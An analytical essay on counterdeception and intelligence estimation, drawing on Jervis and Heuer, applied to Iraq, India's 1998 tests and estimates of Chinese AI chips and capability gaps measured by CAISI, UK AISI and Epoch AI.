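# Counterdeception analysis and estimates of rival nations' AI capabilities

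## How estimates of a rival go wrong without any deception

An intelligence estimate is a judgement, reasoned from incomplete evidence, about what a rival can or will do. Governments have long wanted estimates of rivals' armies, missiles and nuclear programmes, and they now want estimates of AI capabilities, above all China's. Analysts depend on evidence that the rival largely controls. A government can prepare a weapons test at night, a company can keep its best model unreleased, and both choose what to announce.

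An estimate may concern a rival's capability, meaning what it can do, or its intention, meaning what it plans to do, and many errors come from guessing one from the other. Denial is hiding true information from an observer. Deception is a deliberate attempt to make the observer believe something false, and counterdeception is detecting such attempts and limiting their effect on one's judgement. Misperception is a wrong reading of another state's abilities or aims, whether or not anyone intended it.

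Robert Jervis and Richards Heuer did much to explain how misperception happens. Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, researched how states perceive one another, and in 1979 wrote a study for the CIA on why its analysts had been slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall. Heuer, a CIA veteran, adapted the psychology of judgement for working analysts in articles written from 1978 to 1986, which became the book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999). Work on misperception also helps explain deception, because a deceiver does best by reinforcing mistakes that the target is already making.

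### Fitting evidence to beliefs

In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) offered fourteen hypotheses about how states misread each other. The first is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, and do so more strongly when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident of the theory. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some with the wrong colour for the suit. People took longer to recognise a red spade than an ordinary card, and sometimes mistook it for an ordinary one at first. Once they had spotted one odd card, they recognised others much more quickly.

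*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) points out that intelligence analysts work in conditions that make this worse. They start on a problem early, when the evidence is unclear, and experiments show that people who first see a blurred picture keep misreading it after the focus improves. Reports then arrive a few at a time, and no single one is strong enough to overturn the first impression. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts admitted that they had been checking each day's material against the previous day's instead of weighing all the evidence together.

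Jervis was careful not to treat these tendencies simply as failings, writing that too little rigidity "can be as bad as too much". Nobody can interpret a fact without a theory, and anyone who revised a well-supported theory after every awkward observation would never hold one for long. Scientists explain away anomalies daily and are mostly right to, though they sometimes miss a discovery. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had shifted. He knew stars should not move like that, so he put a question mark beside the observation and missed discovering Neptune.

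Another problem with evidence about foreign governments is that it usually supports several readings. Jervis compared interpreting it to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by and a basketball far off can make the same image on the retina, and we would not accuse someone who guessed wrong of distorting the evidence.

Jervis warned against judging analysts by results. Winston Churchill was right about Nazi Germany and Neville Chamberlain was wrong, yet Jervis found no basic difference in how the two men handled evidence. Each fitted every German move into the view he already had. A view that later proves false may even have had more evidence behind it at the time. Judging how well analysts reasoned therefore requires looking at the evidence they had and how they used it, not at whether their estimate proved correct.

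Jervis thought people err more often by clinging to an established view than by dropping one too soon. He developed the argument in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to a review in The Cove, an Australian Army website, one of the book's points is that people do not ordinarily examine their basic beliefs until they face shocks and unpleasant choices.

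His most practical advice was to write down, before events, what evidence would count for and against one's theory. Evidence that fits one theory often fits a competing theory too. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out past the British blockade into the Atlantic, and they took the ships' course as confirmation. But the fleet was on its way to invade Norway, and at that stage its course was the same as it would have been for a breakout. The sighting was genuine but not diagnostic, meaning that it was not much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other.

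### Seeing one plan where there are many

States also see one another as more united and better coordinated than they are. An outsider sees a rival's finished policy but not the bargaining, confusion and botched instructions behind it, so he infers a rational plan, though he knows that no such plan would explain his own government's conduct. During the quarrel over Samoa in the late 1880s, American and German agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy, and each grew more suspicious.

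Jervis was writing about intentions, but the habit of seeing a rival's actions as parts of one plan can also distort an estimate of capability, because scattered and half-finished projects look more formidable when they seem coordinated. Before the 2003 war, American analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was a single actor with steady aims, which seemed a safe assumption about a dictatorship. Jervis (2010) concluded in *Why Intelligence Fails* that Saddam had no coherent plan and lacked complete control.

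Jervis also suspected that statesmen see more hostility than exists. He did not call this simply a mistake, because a government may reasonably fear trusting an enemy more than it fears a needless arms race. This reasoning supports cautious policy, but it does not justify exaggerating the threat in the estimate, because a reader who is unaware of the exaggeration may add a second margin of safety.

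### Mirror-imaging: India, 1998

Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks, wants or builds as one's own side would. American officials made this assumption about India in the spring of 1998.

India began testing nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998. The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) had taken office in late March at the head of a minority coalition, after campaigning on a manifesto that promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". A CIA paper on the new government's prospects, circulated on 13 April, hardly touched on nuclear policy and suggested that no change was imminent, according to *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, recounts that when American officials raised the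 subject, Indian leaders indicated that they would do nothing hasty and were starting a full review of national security.

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah concluded that the intelligence agencies and policymakers had both expected the BJP to behave like Western politicians, who drop parts of their platform once they meet the difficulties of office and would not give up economic advantages for a test they saw no need to carry out. But the BJP meant what it had written. Jeremiah also thought the party was in a hurry because its previous spell in power had lasted only thirteen days. People outside government made the same mistake. Best cites a scholar who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* after the election that the party was unlikely to antagonise the United States by going openly nuclear.

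India did practise denial, so American error was only part of the reason the tests came as a surprise. In 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations at the Pokhran test site, and the Indians may have learned from Washington's protests what the satellites could see. In 1998 crews worked at night, returned heavy equipment to its old parking place by dawn, and hid the shafts under camouflage netting (Clark 2021). Jeremiah attributed the surprise about equally to American failure and Indian secrecy. But this secrecy could hide only the date of the tests. C. Christine Fair, a specialist on South Asia, argues that the tests should have been at most a tactical surprise, because the BJP had so often said it would resume testing.

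The analysts had some grounds for expecting no test. India had tested once, in 1974, and had since come close several times and pulled back, so "no test this year" had been the right forecast for more than two decades. Jeremiah's team could piece together suggestive signs afterwards, but similar activity had been going on at the site for years. But the analysts had no reason to think that the old record still held once a party with different aims had taken over, and they never looked for one because they assumed that the new ministers would weigh the consequences of a test as Americans would.

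Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside specialists when a country goes through a change of this sort, along with people whose job is to press a contrary hypothesis. This can loosen the assumption of sameness, but an analyst who takes it too far can end up treating the rival as wholly alien, as if ordinary limits of money, competence and domestic politics did not apply. No evidence can prove such an estimate wrong, because it allows for the rival doing anything. Jervis, following the political scientist Richard Betts, notes that ordinary expectations about other states are usually correct. More imagination may help an analyst get an unusual case right, but an analyst who applies it to every case will get many standard ones wrong.

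Trying to think like the other side may help analysts avoid both errors, but it is hard because it requires knowing what that side wants, fears and has heard from its own subordinates, which are often the very things in dispute. Without evidence about them, analysts fill the gaps with guesses and mistake the result for empathy. According to Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, quoted in *CIA Declassifies 'Oops' Review on Iraq WMDs* (2012), a 2006 CIA review blamed predispositions that kept analysts from seeing Iraq's weapons "through an Iraqi prism". Jervis replies, in effect, that they had tried. They put themselves in Saddam's place and reasoned correctly that he had strong incentives to get such weapons, but wrongly that he regarded the United States as his main enemy.

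### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no such weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee later judged that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence reporting" (quoted in PBS NewsHour, *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence*, 2004). Jervis published a post-mortem in 2006 and revised it for the 2010 book.

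The analysts knew that they were not seeing a full weapons programme, and their explanation was that Iraq was hiding it. After the 1991 Gulf War they had discovered that they had greatly underestimated Saddam's programmes, partly because of Iraqi deception, and Iraqi officials would later move records out of the back door as UN inspectors arrived at the front. So the analysts took gaps in the evidence as signs of successful concealment. One CIA memo cited years of fruitless searching by inspectors as evidence of how well Iraq had hidden its biological weapons units. Jervis objects that the agencies treated concealment as a given when it was a hypothesis. They never asked what they would expect to see if Iraq had nothing to hide.

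Missing evidence is informative only where there was reason to expect some, and Jervis gives several examples from Iraq. A country rebuilding a centrifuge programme needs many components, but the agencies had no evidence that Iraq was seeking any except aluminium tubes, which turned out to be for rockets. Mobile laboratories making biological weapons should have had safety measures, but there was no sign of any. A major effort to question Iraqi scientists around the world yielded little. CIA officers did not usually ask sources what they had *not* seen, and Jervis doubts that such answers would have reached the analysts anyway.

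Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a programme exists, and thinks that a search would miss a real one six times in ten. If a search finds nothing, the probability should fall to (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1), or 84 per cent. Five empty searches should lower it to about 41 per cent if each had an independent chance of success. An analyst who assumes perfect concealment thinks an empty search is equally likely with or without a programme, and so stays at 90 per cent however many searches fail. Real searches lie somewhere between these cases, because the next team may well miss a hiding place that the first one missed.

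Jervis attributes the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction mainly to its plausibility. Saddam had pursued such weapons before and had used gas in his war with Iran. He had money and skilled technicians, and he had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors when doing so was likely to get him overthrown. He seems to have pretended to have weapons to deter Iran and hold on to power at home, while also trying to disarm enough to have the sanctions lifted. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. An analyst who proposed all this in 2002 would have persuaded nobody, and it is not clear that the evidence available then should have persuaded anyone.

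Jervis faults the analysts for not noticing how much they relied on plausibility. They found a report credible because it fitted their beliefs, then counted it as new evidence for those beliefs. An Iraqi source code-named Curveball made up the mobile laboratories he described, and German intelligence controlled access to him. Because his story matched what analysts already thought, he seemed reliable, and that made the story seem stronger.

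Joshua Rovner (2012), of the US Naval War College, instead blames a collapse in relations between intelligence agencies and policymakers, in which pressure from above produced the flawed estimates. Jervis responds that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes, and that the American agencies resisted heavy pressure to endorse a working alliance between Saddam and al-Qaeda. This is good evidence that the belief could arise without political pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure did not affect how firmly the agencies held it. Jervis accepts that the political climate encouraged excessive certainty, and he suspects that it explains why the agencies did not reassess their views when UN inspectors returned and found no weapons.

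Jervis thinks that analysts who made no errors of craft would probably still have judged that Saddam seemed to be pursuing weapons of mass destruction and probably had some. But they would have been much less certain, and would have admitted how little direct evidence they had. No one can prove this counterfactual, and it depends on how much weight analysts should have given to the searches that found nothing. Jervis also concedes that studying only failures cannot show whether analysts had the same habits when they were right. Still, readers would have had more reason to question a less certain estimate. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN that Iraq could produce biological agents in dried form, which are easy to disperse and highly lethal. The officials who vetted his speech did not know that the claim came from a single source.

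## How to test whether a rival is deceiving you

The analysts who misjudged Iraq assumed concealment too quickly, but an analyst who never suspects deception will eventually be fooled.

*Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980) distinguishes deception that misleads from deception that confuses. In 1941 Germany misled Stalin, who expected an ultimatum before any attack, by passing off its build-up on his border as an exercise linked to the planned invasion of Britain. Before the Normandy landings the Allies confused Hitler by also threatening Scandinavia, southern France, Italy and the eastern Mediterranean, and he kept forces in Norway and the Balkans that he needed in France.

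### Why suspicion is not enough

Heuer argued in 1981 that a deceiver who reinforces what the target already believes will seldom fail, because the target explains away whatever does not fit. During the Second World War, the British tried to discredit a German agent they had turned, hoping the Germans would then trust Britain's other double agents more. The Germans went on believing he was loyal, however blatantly he acted under British direction.

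Exposing a deception may not undo its effects. In one experiment, psychologists asked people to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them feedback unrelated to their performance. Even after learning this, people continued to judge their ability by the feedback. This may be because people think up causes for evidence they receive, and those causes still seem plausible after the evidence is discredited. Heuer inferred that a double agent's reports may keep shaping an analyst's views after the analyst learns who controlled the agent.

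Heuer doubted that being more alert to deception would help much. Analysts who suspect deception trust all their evidence less, so they rely more on what they already believed and are likely to reject reports that contradict it. If the deceiver has been reinforcing those beliefs, the rejected reports are the true ones.

Analysts can also see deception where there is none. Deception is a satisfying explanation because it turns blunders and coincidences into a plan, and colleagues admire the analyst who spots it. It is very hard to disprove because analysts can make almost any observation fit it. Heuer thought this problem had plagued the CIA's efforts to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent Soviet defector, was genuine. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came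 and Egypt did not attack.

Heuer drew support from Barton Whaley, who had studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 per cent of the cases where someone tried it, and 79 per cent of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. Secrecy was never perfect, and there was some warning every time.

In ten cases, detailed plans, five genuine and five fake, reached the enemy before an attack. The victims believed six of the plans, including all five fakes, and the four they rejected were all genuine. They judged only one plan in ten correctly, while tossing a coin would have got about five right. If they had chosen six plans to believe at random, they would have picked all five fakes only about one time in 42.

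This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but the result may be partly due to how Whaley chose his cases. He was collecting surprises and deceptions, and a defender who believes a genuine leaked plan is usually not surprised, so his list may omit such cases. The 91 per cent may also be too high, because a deception that fails early may leave little for historians to find. Heuer noted that historians are less likely to study false suspicions of deception than deceptions that worked. Ten cases are also too few for an analyst to judge how often to believe a leak.

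### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Collecting more intelligence does not necessarily solve the problem. Heuer cited experiments in which extra information generally made people more confident without making them more accurate. He thought analysts should instead compare several explanations, some with deception and some without, against the same evidence. His method for doing this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and a chapter of his 1999 book, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, gives eight steps:

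1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of people who see the problem differently.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but do not.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and set aside evidence that fits all of them equally well.
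5. Take one hypothesis at a time and try to rule it out.
6. Recheck the few items that the conclusion depends on. Could they be wrong, or could the rival have planted them?
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the less likely ones.
8. Say which future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

The table includes deception as one hypothesis among several. Heuer advised analysts to keep it there even when they have no evidence for it, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence. He said they should drop it only if they disprove it, or if they have searched systematically and found nothing.

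This creates a problem at step 5, where Heuer suggests, as a rough ranking, that the hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely. Deception can explain nearly anything, so there will seldom be much evidence against it. An analyst who simply counts the evidence against each hypothesis may therefore favour deception only because it is hard to disprove.

Heuer mentions a refinement at step 3 that deals with this better. For each item of evidence, the analyst estimates its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. If a deceptive rival would be equally inclined to exaggerate its test results and to understate them, exaggerated and understated results each have a likelihood of at most one half, and finding either gives the deception hypothesis little support. A hypothesis that firmly predicted one of them would gain more support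 if it was right and lose much more if it was wrong.

Heuer calls ACH a "proven process" in his chapter, but later experiments have not supported this. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to work with or without ACH on a problem for which the researchers knew the correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. Evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, was mixed, and there was some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. Martha Whitesmith, also in 2019, tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which evidence arrives, and found no significant benefit for either.

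Heuer also recommended the method because it leaves a record of how analysts reached their judgement, a benefit that tests of accuracy do not measure. He insisted that analysts make the decision themselves rather than rely on the table to settle it. These are good reasons to write the table down, but they do not make a conclusion drawn from it more trustworthy.

### An example: which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

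The United States bars Nvidia from selling its advanced Blackwell chips to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its next model on them anyway, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). The official thought the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the company would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. The official also said that DeepSeek planned to credit chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, according to a further Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

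The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Washington was then debating whether to let China buy the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip, and former Biden White House officials immediately used the accusation to argue against sales. An official who wanted tighter controls therefore had a reason to make the accusation and to sound certain. The accusation may still be true, but such an official might make it on weaker evidence than an analyst would want.

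The news outlet The Information had reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled chips, though Nvidia said this "seems far-fetched". Reuters described the official's statement as government confirmation that DeepSeek had used such chips. But the two reports may have drawn on the same intelligence, so an analyst who treated them as independent could be counting one source twice.

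DeepSeek released the model, V4, on 24 April, in a larger Pro version and a smaller Flash version. The Standard reported that DeepSeek did not disclose which processors it had trained V4 on. Huawei said that its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, according to Eduardo Baptista of Reuters. DeepSeek's technical report named both Nvidia and Huawei processors as platforms on which the company had checked one of its techniques, according to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). So the official was at best half right about the publicity, because Huawei claimed some credit but DeepSeek did not say that Huawei's chips had trained the model.

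There were at least four possible explanations in February:

- **Blackwells in China:** DeepSeek trained V4 on banned chips inside China and meant to hide it, as the official said.
- **Blackwells abroad:** DeepSeek used Blackwells in another country, for example by renting them. Chinese companies often do this in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). An investor quoted there points out that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it".
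- **Older Nvidia chips:** DeepSeek used Nvidia's previous generation, called Hopper, as it had for its V3 model. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* took this view when the model came out.
- **Huawei chips:** Huawei's processors did most of the training. ChinaTalk cites Chinese press reports that V4 was late partly because DeepSeek was moving its training software to Huawei's chips, and that a training run failed in mid-2025. These reports make it less likely that Huawei's chips did most of the work.

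Before hearing the official, an analyst might have given these explanations probabilities of 25, 20, 40 and 15 per cent. The probabilities in this example are illustrative, and another analyst could reasonably choose others.

The analyst next asks how probable the official's statement would be under each explanation. It is most probable if it is true, but the official might also have made it because American intelligence detected Blackwells abroad and got the location wrong, or might have exaggerated. The analyst might therefore assign likelihoods of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each likelihood by the starting probability of its explanation gives 0.15, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.015, which add up to 0.305. The new probability that Blackwells are in China is 0.15 divided by 0.305, or 49 per cent.

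The same calculation works for each later piece of evidence. In the table, the first number in each cell is the likelihood, and the percentage is the probability of that explanation after taking the evidence into account.

| Evidence | Blackwells in China | Blackwells abroad | Older Nvidia chips | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 25% | 20% | 40% | 15% |
| The official's accusation | 0.6 → 49% | 0.3 → 20% | 0.2 → 26% | 0.1 → 5% |
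| No public trace of Blackwells in April | 0.95 → 49% | 0.9 → 19% | 1.0 → 27% | 1.0 → 5% |
| DeepSeek does not credit Huawei with the training | 0.5 → 43% | 0.7 → 23% | 0.7 → 34% | 0.1 → 1% |
| Blackwell pattern found in the model in November | 0.9 → 65% | 0.9 → 34% | 0.02 → 1% | 0.02 → under 1% |

The absence of traces in April is weak evidence either way. DeepSeek would have left no Blackwell traces if it had used Hopper or Huawei chips, and the official had predicted that it would remove any traces if it had used Blackwells in China. The clean release therefore doesn't prove DeepSeek's innocence, and treating it as proof of a cover-up would repeat the mistake that analysts made about Iraq.

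DeepSeek's silence about Huawei is more informative, because a Chinese company that had trained a leading model mostly on Chinese chips would have had every reason to announce it. The silence is also slight evidence against the official's account, in which DeepSeek planned to credit Huawei.

Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published the strongest evidence on 12 November in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Its method uses a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A chip generates their random-looking starting values by splitting the work among its processor cores, and chips with different numbers of cores arrange the values differently. Training changes most of these values, but Owen (2026) explains in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that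 some barely change, such as those for words that never came up in training.

Both versions of DeepSeek's V4 matched Blackwell chips, while V3 matched Hopper. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the pattern found in V4, but Unemployment Labs ruled them out for V4-Flash and considered them very unlikely for V4-Pro. DePue once worked for one of DeepSeek's competitors, so he may have a conflict of interest. But DeepSeek has published the weights, so other researchers can check the result, unlike the official's statement.

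The pattern shows which chips created the starting values, but DeepSeek could in principle have created them on Blackwells and then trained on other chips. The table gives the pattern a likelihood of only 0.02 if DeepSeek trained on Hopper or Huawei chips, which leaves the analyst about 99 per cent sure that it trained on Blackwells. If that likelihood were 0.2, the analyst would still be about 90 per cent sure. V4 is therefore poor evidence that Huawei's chips can train a leading model, and an analyst who had assumed that V4 was trained on them would have overestimated Chinese chipmaking.

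The pattern is no evidence of where the chips were. Blackwells in China were nearly twice as probable as Blackwells abroad before November, and they still are afterwards. Most of that difference comes from the anonymous official's accusation. Without it, the same calculation gives 47 per cent for China and 50 per cent for abroad. Heuer's step 6 should expose this kind of dependence on a single piece of evidence.

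The case of Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, gives some support to officials' claims about chips. In July the US government said that Moonshot had bought Blackwell systems and rented time on others abroad (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Unemployment Labs later found the Blackwell pattern in Kimi K3 as well. But this finding again confirms only the type of chip, and the government's statement shows that American officials themselves believed Chinese companies were using Blackwells abroad.

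The location of the chips matters because smuggling and remote access need different remedies. Better enforcement might stop smuggling, but it would not stop a company from legally renting chips abroad. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced rules against such remote use in November. Later that month, a rack of advanced Blackwell chips was found at a data centre in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). This makes smuggling more plausible in general, but does not show what DeepSeek used.

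A rental contract covering the months when DeepSeek trained V4 would be strong evidence that it used Blackwells abroad. Serial numbers from chips in Inner Mongolia, matched to Nvidia's sales records, would be strong evidence of smuggling, especially if documents also showed that V4 ran on those machines. Satellite images of the site would probably help less. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed only about 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, and a cluster that size could be hard to pick out at a large data centre.

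## How to measure the gap between Chinese and American models

Knowing which chips trained DeepSeek V4 does not tell an analyst how capable it is. Most claims about capability come from developers, who want their models to look good, so an analyst needs to know which evidence they could fake. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (Jervis, 1970) divides evidence into signals and indices. A signal, such as a government's boast about its navy, is a statement or action that a liar can produce as easily as an honest person. An index, such as a fleet crossing an ocean, is something observers believe is hard to fake because it depends on what the sender can really do. Jervis added that a deceiver who learns which indices an observer trusts may find ways to manipulate them.

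### Which evidence is hardest to fake

Developers' own test scores are mostly signals, because developers choose which benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) to report and how to run them. Outsiders can repeat a public benchmark, but the developer may have trained the model on its questions, either deliberately or because they were online. A held-out benchmark, whose questions are not public, is much harder to prepare for.

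Test results are even more trustworthy when testers can download the model's weights. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai therefore could not have substituted a stronger model for the test, as a company might if testers had to use its website. Testing a downloaded model on held-out questions is probably the best measure of ability available to outsiders.

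Computing power is hard to fake too, because training needs real chips and electricity. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But computing power is only indirect evidence of ability, since some companies use their chips better than others. A company can also hide chips, as an American official accused DeepSeek of doing.

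These indices protect analysts better against exaggeration than against concealment. A company cannot easily make a weak model solve unfamiliar problems, but it can release a model weaker than its best one. A score therefore sets only a minimum for what the developer can do.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench is CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation that only a few outside parties may have seen.

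CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) assigns each AI model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it depends only on the difference between the two. CAISI found the abilities that best fitted all the results, weighting the five fields equally, and converted them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800.

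CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged American models by about 8 months, because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about 2 months old.

On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93 per cent. If DeepSeek solves a task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61 per cent of the time. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the lead is between about 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times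 the odds.

The difference looks smaller on whole benchmarks, because they include tasks that both models solve and tasks that both fail. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent and DeepSeek 46 per cent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about four times DeepSeek's.

There are two main objections to CAISI's result. The first is that outsiders cannot check whether PortBench is fair, because CAISI has kept its tasks secret and has not yet described it in detail. The second is that the American government was evaluating its rival's models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it showed "American AI dominates".

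CAISI replies that it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing DeepSeek's results. An agency could still begin with tests on which it expected American models to do well. But CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science benchmark, which suggests that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying to belittle the model would be unlikely to do. DeepSeek also scored well below Opus 4.6 on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI did not write, at 46 per cent against 63. The possibility of bias is a good reason to want other testers' results, but not to prefer DeepSeek's own.

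CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 and found a smaller lag of six months. The model came out in June 2026 and was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

### Testing cyber skills

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights are private, but only in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

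CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent, but they used different sets of tasks, which makes it less likely that either result came from an odd choice of tests.

Later that month they jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench, one of the tests, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76 for the leading American models. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any code on the target. The American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. If K3 had a one-in-ten chance of success on each flaw, it would fail on all 41 only about 1 per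 cent of the time, so its result was probably not bad luck.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

These results have several limits. K3's weights were not yet public, and the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how it was hosted. They based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, which covers flaws in a single piece of software. The simulated network had no defenders. The institutes also turned off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. That is the right choice for comparing what developers can build, but it overstates the gap between the models the public can use.

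Z.ai has since released GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that it was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In November the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in areas such as cybersecurity. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), cites an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But this example implies a lag of about five months, which is close to six.

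### Why estimates of the lag differ

Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Amazon has released one too, and some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. An average over such a long period changes slowly, so it is a poor measure of the current gap.

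The choice of tests matters even more. Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and only 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones, and the results for recent Chinese models alone were much the same. V4 Pro, which CAISI put 8 months behind, was only 2.2 months behind on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

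Other published figures give the gap as a percentage rather than a length of time. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in 2026. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg analysts put it at 6 per cent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. Such percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 per cent on one mathematics contest, but on a set of hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent and V4 Pro about 32 per cent. The gap between two models can also shrink simply because both are approaching full marks.

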